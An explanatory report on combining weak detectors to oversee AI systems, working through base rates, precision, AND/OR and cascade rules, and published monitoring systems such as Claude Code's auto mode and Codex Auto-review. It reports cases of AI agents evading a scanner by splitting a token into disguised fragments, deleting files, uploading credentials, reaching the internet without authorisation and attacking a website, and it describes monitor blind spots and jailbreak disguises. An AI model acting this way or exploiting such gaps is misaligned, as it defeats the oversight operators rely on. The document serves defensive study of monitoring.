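# Combining Weak Detectors for AI Oversight When Failures Are Rare and Labels Few

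## Detectors, ensembles and how their errors are counted

Developers cannot yet guarantee that the AI systems they release will behave as intended, so they monitor those systems in use, mostly automatically. A *detector* is any automated check that reads a piece of a system's work and returns a score or a yes/no verdict. It looks for *failures*, such as an AI agent deleting files that nobody asked it to delete or a chatbot giving out instructions for a chemical weapon.

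Every detector misses some failures and flags some harmless work. A *weak detector* does better than chance but errs too often to be relied on alone. Operators therefore combine several detectors into an *ensemble*, which merges their outputs into one decision. They hope that one detector will catch what another misses. This depends on the rule used to combine the outputs and on how often the detectors err on the same items. Operators can learn how often detectors miss the same failures only by studying failures, which are scarce.

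### What detectors watch, and what follows a flag

The smallest unit in common use is the single action. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps using tools, and each command it runs or web page it fetches is one action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has an "auto mode" in which an automated check replaces the user's click on "approve". According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check runs before each action, and a chain of commands joined together counts as one action.

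For a chatbot, which mostly produces answers, the natural unit is the exchange, meaning the user's prompt together with the model's reply. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) moved to this unit in *Constitutional Classifiers++* after attackers got past an earlier Anthropic system that read prompts and replies separately. Some attackers had the model call chemicals "food flavorings", so the reply looked innocent to a detector that had not seen the prompt.

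The largest unit is the whole session, also called a trajectory. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that shows why this unit is useful. A scanner blocked an internal model from using an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rebuilt it at run time, so that the token never appeared in one piece. Each step could look acceptable by itself, but together the steps plainly evaded the scanner.

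The operator decides what counts as a failure, and a failure need not involve malice. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists ordinary mistakes alongside unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. Most incidents in Anthropic's internal log involve overeager agents. Agents have deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and attempted changes to a live database.

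Systems respond to a flag in different ways. The system that Cunningham and colleagues built refuses the request. In auto mode, the agent is told that its action was blocked and why, and it looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool stops and turns to the user. OpenAI's session-level detector can pause the work and alert the user, who resumes it if the alarm was false. Other operators send flagged items to human reviewers. The response determines how disruptive a false alarm is. Anthropic says that a false alarm in auto mode leads to a single retry by the agent, while one sent to human review takes up a person's time.

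### Kinds of detector

The simplest detectors are rules, which are fixed lists and patterns written by hand. Auto mode has a list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, and lets them run without further checks. Rules take little compute and anyone can inspect them, but they cover only the cases their writers thought of.

An *activation probe* is a small classifier that monitors a language model using its activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes for every token (a word or part of a word). The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe requires very little extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on a mid-sized open model, compared with 8 billion for a small separate language model. But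 probes can fail on inputs unlike their training data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes on Google's Gemini models could detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A simple probe trained on short prompts missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks placed inside very long prompts, though better designs closed most of that gap.

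A language model can also serve as a detector. The operator gives a general-purpose model a prompt describing the failure, followed by the item to check, and the model returns a verdict. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, describe this practice as now common, alongside traditional security monitoring. The detector may read an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. A developer with labelled examples can also train the model on them, which is called fine-tuning, but this does not always help much. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, fine-tuned a small open model on 153,581 examples of good and bad behaviour, and the improvement was largely limited to the kinds of misbehaviour in the training data.

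Human reviewers' errors can be counted the same way as detectors' errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the permission prompts of a coding session. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them less careful. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not measure false alarms.

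Deployed systems mix these kinds. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the company's internal layers in order: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation, and human response. The production system of Cunningham and colleagues is a *cascade*, in which a detector that uses little compute selects the items that a more compute-intensive one examines. A probe runs on every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned language model, and a weighted average of the two scores determines the final decision. In other ensembles, every detector runs on every item, and the system flags an item either if any detector flags it (the *OR rule*) or only if all of them do (the *AND rule*).

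### Four outcomes and the rates they yield

The running example is an invented deployment whose agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 100 are failures. Detector A flags 80% of the failures and 1% of the harmless actions, while Detector B flags 70% and 2%. Human reviewers can read 300 alerts a day.

Any action is either a failure or harmless, and a detector either flags it or lets it pass. That makes four outcomes, and for detector A the daily counts are these:

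| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Failures | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 9,999 (false positives) | 989,901 (true negatives) | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,079 | 989,921 | 1,000,000 |

*Recall* is the share of failures that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100. The *miss rate* is the share it doesn't flag, here 20%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 9,999 out of 999,900, or 1%. Each of these rates is calculated from a single row of the table, and none of them changes if failures become more or less common, as long as the failures and the harmless items stay the same in kind. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are failures, here 80 out of 10,079, or 0.8%, and is calculated from a single column. The *base rate* is the share of all items that are failures, here 0.01%. Yang and colleagues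 call the false-positive rate the false alarm rate, and Anthropic calls the miss rate the false-negative rate.

The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are false. Detector A has a false-positive rate of 1%, but 99.2% of its alerts are false because harmless actions outnumber failures 9,999 to one.

Detector B produces 70 true alerts and 19,998 false ones, for a precision of 0.35%. If either detector were used alone, the reviewers could read only about 3% of A's alerts or 1.5% of B's.

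The *likelihood ratio* of a detector's output is how many times more probable that output is on a failure than on a harmless item. It measures how strongly the output indicates a failure, and it does not depend on the base rate. A flag from A has a ratio of 0.80 / 0.01 = 80, and a flag from B has a ratio of 0.70 / 0.02 = 35. When A does not flag an action, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.99, or about 0.2, so the action is less likely to be a failure than it was before A checked it, but it could still be one.

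### Thresholds and the ROC curve

Most detectors return a score, and the operator picks a *threshold* above which an item is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also flags more harmless items, so recall and the false-positive rate rise together. The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots recall against the false-positive rate across all thresholds. Random guessing gives a straight diagonal, because it flags the same share of failures as of harmless items. A useful detector's curve bends above the diagonal, towards the corner where recall is 100% and the false-positive rate is zero.

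People often summarize the curve by the area under it. For rare failures this can mislead, because the area gives weight to thresholds that produce more alerts than any operator could handle. In the running example, a limit of 300 alerts a day corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 0.03%, and only the far left edge of the curve falls within it.

A language model that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, so it gives a single pair of false-alarm and miss rates. The operator can still shift these rates by changing the instructions. The first stage of auto mode answers in a single token, under instructions to "err on the side of blocking". In Anthropic's tests, it flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real overeager ones. A second stage rechecks the flagged actions, reasoning step by step. Together, the two stages flagged 0.4% of harmless actions and missed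 17% of the overeager ones. The second stage therefore removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the miss rate.

The error rates also depend on which items the tester collected. In the comparison by Kramár and colleagues, a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts but 14% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. It missed 9% of plainly worded attack requests and 21% of requests that another model had disguised as stories. A single false-positive rate is therefore an average over some mix of easy and hard items, and it will hold in deployment only if the mix stays the same.

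### Fixing the unit of counting

The operator must define what counts as one item before any of these rates has a meaning. Suppose that the million daily actions of the running example fall into 10,000 sessions of 100 actions each, and that a session counts as flagged if detector A flags any action in it. If false alarms were independent, an entirely harmless session would have a probability of 0.99^100, or 37%, of producing none, so detector A would have a false-positive rate of 1% per action and 63% per session. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, because an unusual but harmless task can set off a detector repeatedly. Clustering would lower the session rate, though it is unlikely to fall as low as 1%.

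The base rate and the detection rate also change with the unit being counted, even though the detector stays the same. If the 100 failures were in 100 different sessions, 1% of sessions would contain a failure, a hundred times the rate per action. If a failure consisted of five bad actions, and A had an independent 80% chance of catching each, A would catch at least one of them 99.97% of the time.

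Anthropic's published figures for auto mode show the same gap between per-action and per-session rates. The false-positive rate was 0.4% per action on Anthropic's internal traffic, while about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included at least one block. These figures are compatible because, at 0.4% per action, a session of 26 actions has about a 10% chance of a false block, and some of Gusto's blocks were presumably correct.

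The problem is subtler for detectors that run while a reply is still being written. The probe of Cunningham and colleagues scores every token, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges, and a single flag cuts off the rest of the reply. Users are therefore affected by errors per exchange, however accurate the probe looks on individual tokens.

### Few failures, and fewer labelled ones

Failures are rare in the traffic of a reasonably well-behaved system. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that five months of internal use at OpenAI produced tens of millions of coding sessions, about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and no alerts at the highest level. There was at most about one moderate-severity alert per 10,000 sessions, and many of the alerts came from staff testing the system. An alert is not necessarily a failure, and the count excludes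 any failures the detector missed.

Labelled failures are even rarer, because someone has to notice each failure, record it and confirm what it was. To test auto mode, Anthropic had 10,000 real tool calls from its employees but only 52 real overeager actions. One more miss among the 52 would raise the miss rate by almost two percentage points, whereas one more false alarm among the 10,000 would raise the false-positive rate by only 0.01 percentage points.

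When failures are rare, a detector's false-positive rate is much easier to estimate than its recall, because harmless items are easy to collect. In the running example, a random sample of 10,000 actions contains one failure on average, so an operator can treat the whole sample as harmless and use the share flagged as the false-positive rate. The share of all live traffic that a detector flags is nearly as good an estimate (1.008% for detector A, against a true false-positive rate of 1%). The 0.05% of production traffic that Cunningham and colleagues report as flagged is therefore good evidence about false alarms but no evidence about recall. Measuring recall requires a set of failures, and to find 52 by random sampling, the operator would have to label about 520,000 actions.

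Because real failures are scarce, testers also use failures they make or provoke. Yang and colleagues built a test set of 3,010 items, exactly half of them misbehaviour. This mix works well for measuring recall, but the precision measured on it does not apply to live traffic, where misbehaviour is much rarer. Manufactured failures may also be easier to catch than real ones. Auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, compared with 17% of the 52 real actions. The synthetic attempts were all of one type, so the difference may partly reflect the type of failure as well as how hard it was to catch, but Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". Even 17% may understate the true miss rate, because the 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, which excludes failures that nobody noticed.

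The shortage of labelled failures is a bigger problem for an ensemble, because its performance depends on how often the detectors miss the same failure. In a test on 52 failures, detector A would miss about ten and detector B about sixteen. If their misses were unrelated, they would have about three in common, and an operator would have to estimate how well A covers for B from those three cases.

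## How rare failures make most alerts false

A detector with a low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alerts when failures are rare, as the counts for detector A showed. Bayes' theorem relates precision exactly to the base rate and the detector's error rates.

### Bayes' theorem and its odds form

Suppose an operator checks N items, with base rate b, recall r and false-positive rate f. The N × b failures produce N × b × r true alerts, and the N × (1 − b) harmless items produce N × (1 − b) × f false ones. Precision is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts, and N cancels out:

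precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Bayes' theorem turns the probability of a flag given a failure into the probability of a failure given a flag. For detector A, the result is 0.00008 / (0.00008 + 0.009999), or 0.8%.

The theorem is easier to use with odds, meaning the number of failures for each harmless item. Dividing true alerts by false ones gives:

odds after a flag = b / (1 − b) × r / f

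The first factor is the base-rate odds and the second is the likelihood ratio. In the running example, the base-rate odds are 1 to 9,999. A flag from A multiplies them by 80, to about 1 to 125, and a flag from B multiplies them by 35, to about 1 to 286. For an alert to be as likely true as false, the likelihood ratio would have to be 9,999. No single weak detector comes close to that, which is one reason to combine several.

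Doubling recall has the same effect on the odds that an alert is true as halving the false-positive rate, but recall cannot exceed 100%, so raising it improves precision little. If A caught every failure, its precision would rise from 0.8% to 1.0%. If A's false-positive rate fell to 0.1% instead, its precision would be 7.4%, and at 0.01% it would be 44%.

The table shows the false-positive rate that a detector with 80% recall needs in order to reach a given precision.

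| Base rate | For 10% precision | For 50% precision | For 90% precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 7.3% | 0.81% | 0.090% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.072% | 0.0080% | 0.00089% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00072% | 0.000080% | 0.0000089% |

Perfect recall would raise each allowed false-positive rate in the table by only a quarter. At the running example's base rate, detector A's false-positive rate is 125 times the highest rate that would give 50% precision. The last entry in the table allows one false alarm in about 11 million harmless items.

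### Axelsson's argument about computer intrusions

People tend to judge a positive result by the test's accuracy and forget how rare the condition is, which psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Its example is a hypothetical site with 1,000,000 log records and two intrusions a day. Each intrusion leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000 records.

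At that base rate, a detector with perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 has a precision of 66%. Lowering its recall to 70% reduces precision only to 58%. If the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision drops to about 2% even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. He advised operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect to catch, rather than with the number of harmless events.

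He also looked at what an operator can learn from the absence of an alarm. When intrusions are this rare, almost everything that passes is harmless, however good or bad the detector is. Likewise, 99.998% of the actions that A passes in the running example are harmless, but this is mostly because failures are rare, since 99.99% of actions were harmless before A checked any of them.

Axelsson then compared his requirement with published test results. The detectors that looked for unusual behaviour had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. A few other systems came close to the requirement, though he doubted how well their results would carry over to real networks.

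The requirement of 1 in 100,000 depends on assumptions that Axelsson called subjective. He guessed the base rate, treated all intrusions as one kind and fixed the size of an event at ten records. He also found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Other assumptions would give a different requirement under the same formula.

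Later work has qualified the practical conclusion more than the arithmetic. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same problem and points out that acting on every alarm is expensive, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" instead. On this view, low precision is a reason not to react strongly to a single alert, but the alert still has some value.

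### The same calculation for AI agents

Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, made this calculation for detectors that watch coding agents. The failures they studied include stealing data, destroying files and planting backdoors. They had language models write the agent runs, based on 127 patterns drawn from real incidents and security databases. They tested the detectors on 108 runs with a failure and 108 clean ones.

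One detector, a prompted GPT-4.1-mini, had 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-positive rate, for a likelihood ratio of 17. Felicia and colleagues projected that its precision would be about 60% at a base rate of 8.1%, the share of failures in their larger collection of 7,935 runs. The table extends the projection to lower base rates and adds two other detectors from the same test. A prompted o4-mini had 88% recall and a 0.9% false-positive rate, and a set of 847 hand-written patterns had 86.1% recall and a 77.8% false-positive rate.

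| Base rate | GPT-4.1-mini | o4-mini | 847 patterns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 94% | 99% | 53% |
| 8.1% | 60% | 90% | 8.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 8.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.01% | 0.17% | 0.97% | 0.011% |

The patterns catch most failures, but their likelihood ratio is only 1.1, so a flag from them raises the odds of a failure by just 10%. The o4-mini detector misses more failures than the GPT-4.1-mini one, but its precision is more than five times as high when failures are rare.

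These projections depend on false-positive rates measured on only 108 clean runs. The 5.6% rate represents six false alarms and the 0.9% rate just one, so a second false alarm would have halved o4-mini's likelihood ratio. The rates also depend on which clean runs are used. On a different set of 1,278 runs, the GPT-4.1-mini detector flagged 36.4% of the clean ones and caught only 62% of the failures, which would give a precision of 13% at the 8.1% base rate. Felicia and colleagues attribute the difference in false alarms to the clean runs' templates, which made those runs unusually hard for this detector.

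They also call 8.1% a realistic, even conservative, base rate because other studies report failure rates from 24% to 82%. Several of those figures come from benchmarks designed to provoke failures, so they are weak evidence of how often failures occur in ordinary use.

### How often deployed systems misbehave

The most detailed figures for ordinary use come from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4. Rates ranged from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000 replies. The most common was presenting information as true when the model's own reasoning indicated it was not. Unsafe assistance with self-harm occurred in 3.7 replies per 100,000. The sample excluded business customers, programming agents and conversations with attached files.

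Rates for agents can be much higher if failure is defined broadly. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied a coding agent used by developers at Meta and found misbehaviour in 29.2% of about 42,800 runs. They counted ignored instructions, unrequested changes, endless loops and repeated failures to use a tool correctly as misbehaviour. Anthropic reports a narrower class of unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs of its model Mythos 5.1, so the running example's base rate of 1 in 10,000 is not extreme.

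The next table shows what these rates would mean for a detector with A's recall and false-positive rate, if it performed equally well on every kind of failure.

| What was counted | Source | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Agent runs with any misbehaviour | Nanda and colleagues | 29.2% | 97% |
| Replies with fabricated facts | Williams and colleagues | 0.32% | 21% |
| Replies with disallowed sexual content | Williams and colleagues | 0.11% | 8% |
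| Replies with unsafe help on self-harm | Williams and colleagues | 0.0037% | 0.3% |

Both teams used language models to label the traffic, so all of these base rates are the share of items flagged, which includes false alarms and leaves out misses. These errors can greatly distort the rates for the rarest categories. If the grader wrongly flagged just 2 in 100,000 harmless replies, false alarms would make up more than half of the measured self-harm rate. Williams and colleagues validated their graders but acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect.

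Base rates also change over time. Across four successive models, the measured rate of extremist content was 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies. When failures are this rare, precision is nearly proportional to the base rate, so an unchanged detector would have been more than five times as precise on the fourth model as on the third.

Failure rates on difficult test prompts cannot stand in for live rates, because no single factor converts one into the other. OpenAI keeps a set of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content on 16.9% of the relevant prompts in this set, about 1,200 times the live rate. The ratio was about 60 for sexual content. For extremism, the model failed on none of the prompts, although such failures did occur in live traffic.

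Collections of incidents show that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, but they give no base rate without a count of the harmless sessions. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), for example, gathers reports of deployed systems acting against the intentions of their users or developers, and presents them as "proofs of existence". For the most serious failures, there may be no usable estimate. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million.

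### Choosing a summary metric

*Accuracy*, the share of all items that a detector classifies correctly, is nearly useless when failures are rare. Detector A classifies 99.0% of actions correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% correctly.

Test sets with many failures make precision look higher than it would be in deployment, where failures are rare. On a set that is half failures, like the one Yang and colleagues built, detector A's precision would be 98.8%. An operator can correct for this by putting the measured recall and false-positive rate into Bayes' theorem with a realistic base rate, but the test set must contain enough harmless items to measure a very small false-positive rate. Yang and colleagues' set has 1,505 harmless items, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 0.07%, more than eight times the highest rate that allows 50% precision in the running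 example.

The area under the ROC curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, but it can mislead. For example, a narrow detector that gives its highest scores to 40% of the failures and scores everything else at random has an area of 0.70. A broad detector that catches 95% of failures at a 5% false-positive rate has an area of 0.95 if its ROC curve runs straight from the origin to that point and then straight to the top right corner. Yet at a false-positive rate of 0.03%, roughly what the reviewers in the running example can handle, the narrow detector catches 40 failures a day and the broad one catches about 0.6.

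An ROC curve can still be informative if the reader looks only at its left edge. Axelsson cut off the horizontal axis at 5% in one diagram and at 0.01% in another, because the relevant region would otherwise have been too small to see.

A *precision-recall curve* plots precision against recall as the threshold changes, so it shows how many false alerts come with each gain in recall. In the running example, the narrow detector's precision would stay close to 100% until its recall reached 40%, then fall steeply. The broad detector's precision would never exceed 0.19%. But the curve depends on the base rate, so almost any detector looks good on a test set that is half failures, and curves from two test sets are comparable only if both sets have the same share of failures. The part of the curve at the highest thresholds is also computed from very few items, so one high-scoring false alarm can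 change it considerably.

The alternative is to report recall at a fixed, low false-positive rate, such as 0.03%. This recall does not depend on the base rate, and the operator can convert the false-positive rate into a number of false alarms. But the choice of rate can be arbitrary, and a detector with higher recall than another at 0.1% may have lower recall at 0.01%. Measuring such low rates also takes a lot of harmless data, since 10,000 harmless items would produce only about three false alarms at 0.03%.

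A yes/no detector has no threshold to adjust, but Axelsson points out that an operator can still reach lower rates by choosing at random, for example by acting on only some of the flags. If reviewers in the running example read a random 300 of detector A's 10,079 alerts, they would find between two and three failures a day on average. In practice, A's recall would fall from 80% to 2.4%.

An operator who knows how many alerts reviewers can read should therefore report recall at the false-positive rate that keeps alerts within that limit. Reporting precision at several plausible base rates also helps, because the true base rate is rarely known.

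### When low precision is acceptable

Axelsson assumed that a person would deal with every alarm. If the response is automatic and has little downside, alerts can be worth acting on at far lower precision. An alert with a 1% chance of being true justifies any response whose downside is less than a hundredth of the harm it would prevent.

In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a false alarm usually just makes the agent retry once. At its published rates of 0.4% false positives and 17% misses, and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, only about 2% of its blocks would be correct. Wink responds even more mildly, adding written advice to the agent's context without stopping the agent or notifying the user. Nanda and colleagues still required at least 80% precision from Wink's detectors, which is much easier to achieve when almost a third of runs go wrong.

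Serious failures can justify low precision even when checking the alerts takes a lot of work. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to the internet. A first scan looked for signs such as public IP addresses and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed all the flagged transcripts. The search found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about.

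An incident can involve more than one transcript. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026), one model attacked a real company's website in four runs. But even if the incidents covered a hundred transcripts in total, only about 1 in 92,000 of the first scan's flags would have been correct. Anthropic could accept so many false flags because a model did the second reading, and because the failures included an attack on outside systems and the upload of a malicious software package.

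## The AND rule and the OR rule

In the running example, an alert needs a likelihood ratio of 9,999 to be as likely true as false, and neither detector's flags come close. The AND rule gets much closer, but it misses every failure that only one detector catches. The OR rule catches those failures too, but it also raises every false alarm that either detector raises.

### Two detectors

Both rules are easy to analyze if the detectors are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether an item is a failure or harmless, one detector's output gives no further information about the other's. Real detectors often err on the same items, so the results below are a starting point rather than a forecast of real performance.

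Write r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. Under the AND rule, both detectors must flag the item, so their probabilities multiply:

recall (AND) = r_A × r_B

false-positive rate (AND) = f_A × f_B

The OR rule lets an item through only if both detectors do, so it is the probabilities of passing that multiply:

recall (OR) = 1 − (1 − r_A) × (1 − r_B)

false-positive rate (OR) = 1 − (1 − f_A) × (1 − f_B)

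When both false-positive rates are small, the last expression is almost exactly their sum.

In the running example, the AND rule has a recall of 56% and a false-positive rate of 0.02%. It produces 56 true alerts and 200 false ones a day, for a precision of 22%. Reviewers can read 300 alerts a day, so they could read all of these. The OR rule has a recall of 94% and a false-positive rate of 2.98%. It produces about 29,800 false alerts a day, for a precision of 0.3%. Reviewers who read a random 300 of its alerts would find about one failure a day, compared with 56 under the AND rule.

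When independent detectors all flag an item, their likelihood ratios multiply, which follows from dividing the AND rule's recall by its false-positive rate. Here the combined ratio is 80 × 35 = 2,800, which raises the odds of a failure from 1:9,999 to about 1:3.6. A detector with recall r and false-positive rate f contributes a ratio of (1 − r) / (1 − f) when it does not flag the item, so every combination of verdicts has its own likelihood ratio.

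| Verdicts | Failures a day | Harmless actions a day | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both flag | 56 | 200 | 2,800 |
| Only A flags | 24 | 9,799 | 24 |
| Only B flags | 14 | 19,798 | 7 |
| Neither flags | 6 | 970,103 | 0.06 |

The OR rule treats the top three rows alike. Its alerts have a likelihood ratio of only 32, slightly below that of a flag from B alone, because the few actions that both detectors flag are mixed with almost 30,000 that only one detector flags.

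AND and OR are two of 16 possible rules for combining two yes/no verdicts, because the verdicts can come out in four combinations and an operator could choose to flag any subset of the four. Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, call a rule efficient if no other rule improves on one of its error rates without worsening the other. They note that for two independent tests that are better than chance, the efficient rules are AND, OR and one of the tests by itself. In the running example that test is A, which has higher recall and fewer false alarms than B.

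### Serial and parallel testing

Medicine has used these rules the longest. Medical papers use "sensitivity" to mean recall, and they report "specificity", which is one minus the false-positive rate. They call the OR rule "believe the positive" and the AND rule "believe the negative", as Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) explain in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed*.

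In parallel testing, every patient takes every test, while in serial testing, whether a patient takes the next test depends on the result of the previous one. Böttcher and colleagues show that this choice doesn't affect the error rates. Under the AND rule, for example, one negative result makes the combined result negative, so skipping the other test doesn't change it.

Serial testing reduces the number of tests, and for rare conditions the reduction is far larger under the AND rule than under the OR rule. If detector A runs first in the running example, B has to check only the 10,079 actions that A flags, so the two detectors run about 1.01 million checks a day instead of 2 million. Under the OR rule, B would have to check the 989,921 actions that A passes, so the total would fall only to about 1.99 million.

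HIV screening is a standard example of serial testing. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* describes using a highly sensitive test first, then a highly specific one to confirm the positives. The confirming test can be slow or expensive because few people need it. The combination misses more infections than either test would alone. With sensitivities of 95% and 80%, two independent tests would together detect 76% of infections.

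In practice, combined tests perform roughly as the formulas predict. *Evaluation of the comparative accuracy of the complement fixation test* covers four tests for glanders, a bacterial disease of horses. The best pair reached 99.6% sensitivity under the OR rule, and all six pairs had a specificity of at least 99.9% under the AND rule. Unlike weak detectors, these tests were already accurate individually.

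The OR rule can also fail to improve sensitivity. Fanshawe and colleagues analysed results from patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. If the two tests' errors had been independent, together they would have caught 99% of cancers. But the repeat test missed the same 10% of cancers as the first, so sensitivity stayed at 90%.

### At least k of n

With more than two detectors, an operator can choose a rule between the extremes by flagging an item when at least k of n detectors flag it. The OR rule is the case k = 1, and the AND rule is the case k = n. To find the recall under conditional independence, add up the probabilities of every combination of verdicts with at least k flags. If all n detectors have the same recall r, the sum is:

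recall = Σ C(n, j) × r^j × (1 − r)^(n − j), for j from k to n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j detectors out of n. Replacing r with f gives the false-positive rate. For a two-out-of-three vote among detectors with different recalls, the formula is:

recall = r₁r₂ + r₁r₃ + r₂r₃ − 2 × r₁r₂r₃

The subtraction is needed because each of the three products includes the case where all three detectors flag, so their sum counts that case three times instead of once.

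Suppose that the operator in the running example had three independent detectors, all as good as A.

| Rule | Recall | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At least 1 of 3 (OR) | 99.2% | 29,698 | 0.3% |
| At least 2 of 3 | 89.6% | 298 | 23% |
| All 3 (AND) | 51.2% | 1 | 98% |

The two-out-of-three vote has higher recall and fewer false alerts than detector A, which alone has 80% recall and 9,999 false alerts a day. But a majority vote raises recall only when the individual detectors catch more than half of the failures. Three independent detectors with 40% recall each would catch only 35% by majority vote. Voting would still reduce false alerts, because false-positive rates are normally far below one half.

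Counting votes gives every detector equal weight, which wastes information when one is much more trustworthy than the others. Böttcher and colleagues compared all 256 possible rules for combining three COVID-19 antigen tests, made by Abbott, Innova and Siemens. The Siemens test had a median specificity of 100% in published studies. One of the efficient rules gives a positive result if the Siemens test is positive or if both of the others are. Assuming the published medians and independent errors, this rule has a sensitivity of 85%, compared with 69% for the Siemens test alone, and adds only about 3 false positives per 100,000 healthy people. Such a search quickly becomes unwieldy, since four tests allow 65,536 rules. It also requires error rates that operators with few labelled failures can only guess at.

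### Filters followed by a check

Many AI systems use the AND rule under other names. For example, a cascade that acts only on items flagged by both its filter and its later check is serial testing under the AND rule, so the later check cannot recover items the filter misses.

OpenAI used this arrangement to monitor GPT-5 for help with biological weapons. A topical classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then checks those conversations for dangerous content. The classifier found 96.0% of biology conversations in its test set, and the reasoning model found 83.8% of the dangerous content in a different, deliberately difficult set. If both rates held for the same conversations and the errors were independent, the system would catch about 80% of dangerous content. This figure is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different test sets.

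The filter can be a sandbox instead of a model. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach, and Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, runs its agents in one. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Codex mode called Auto-review, in which a separate model examines only the actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions went to the reviewer, which refused 7. The agent found a safer route after four of the refusals and asked the user after the other three.

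The reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions in testing, but that figure applies only to actions that reach the reviewer. If a fifth of all failures happened inside the sandbox, the whole system's recall could not exceed about 72%, though the sandbox limits how much damage those failures can do. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox without facing review.

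### Claude Code's auto mode

The auto mode that Anthropic introduced for Claude Code in March 2026 is a useful case because Anthropic published error rates both for its filter and for the whole sequence. An action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies its ordinary permission rules. Tools that cannot change anything run immediately, as do commands that the user has approved in advance. Auto mode suspends approvals broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as permission to run any Python command.
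2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because the user can inspect and undo them with version control.
3. Everything else goes to a quick filter, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. A language model, Sonnet 4.6 at launch, reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and gives a one-token verdict.
4. If the quick filter flags the action, the same model reads the same material again, this time with an instruction to reason carefully before it decides. Auto mode blocks the action only if this reasoning check also flags it.

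Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from the model's input so that the agent cannot argue its way past the check, and removes tool output because it may contain instructions planted by an attacker. Including this material also lowered performance on the set of overeager actions.

Anthropic deliberately set the quick filter to flag too much. In its tests on 10,000 ordinary tool calls and 52 real overeager actions, adding the reasoning check cut the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

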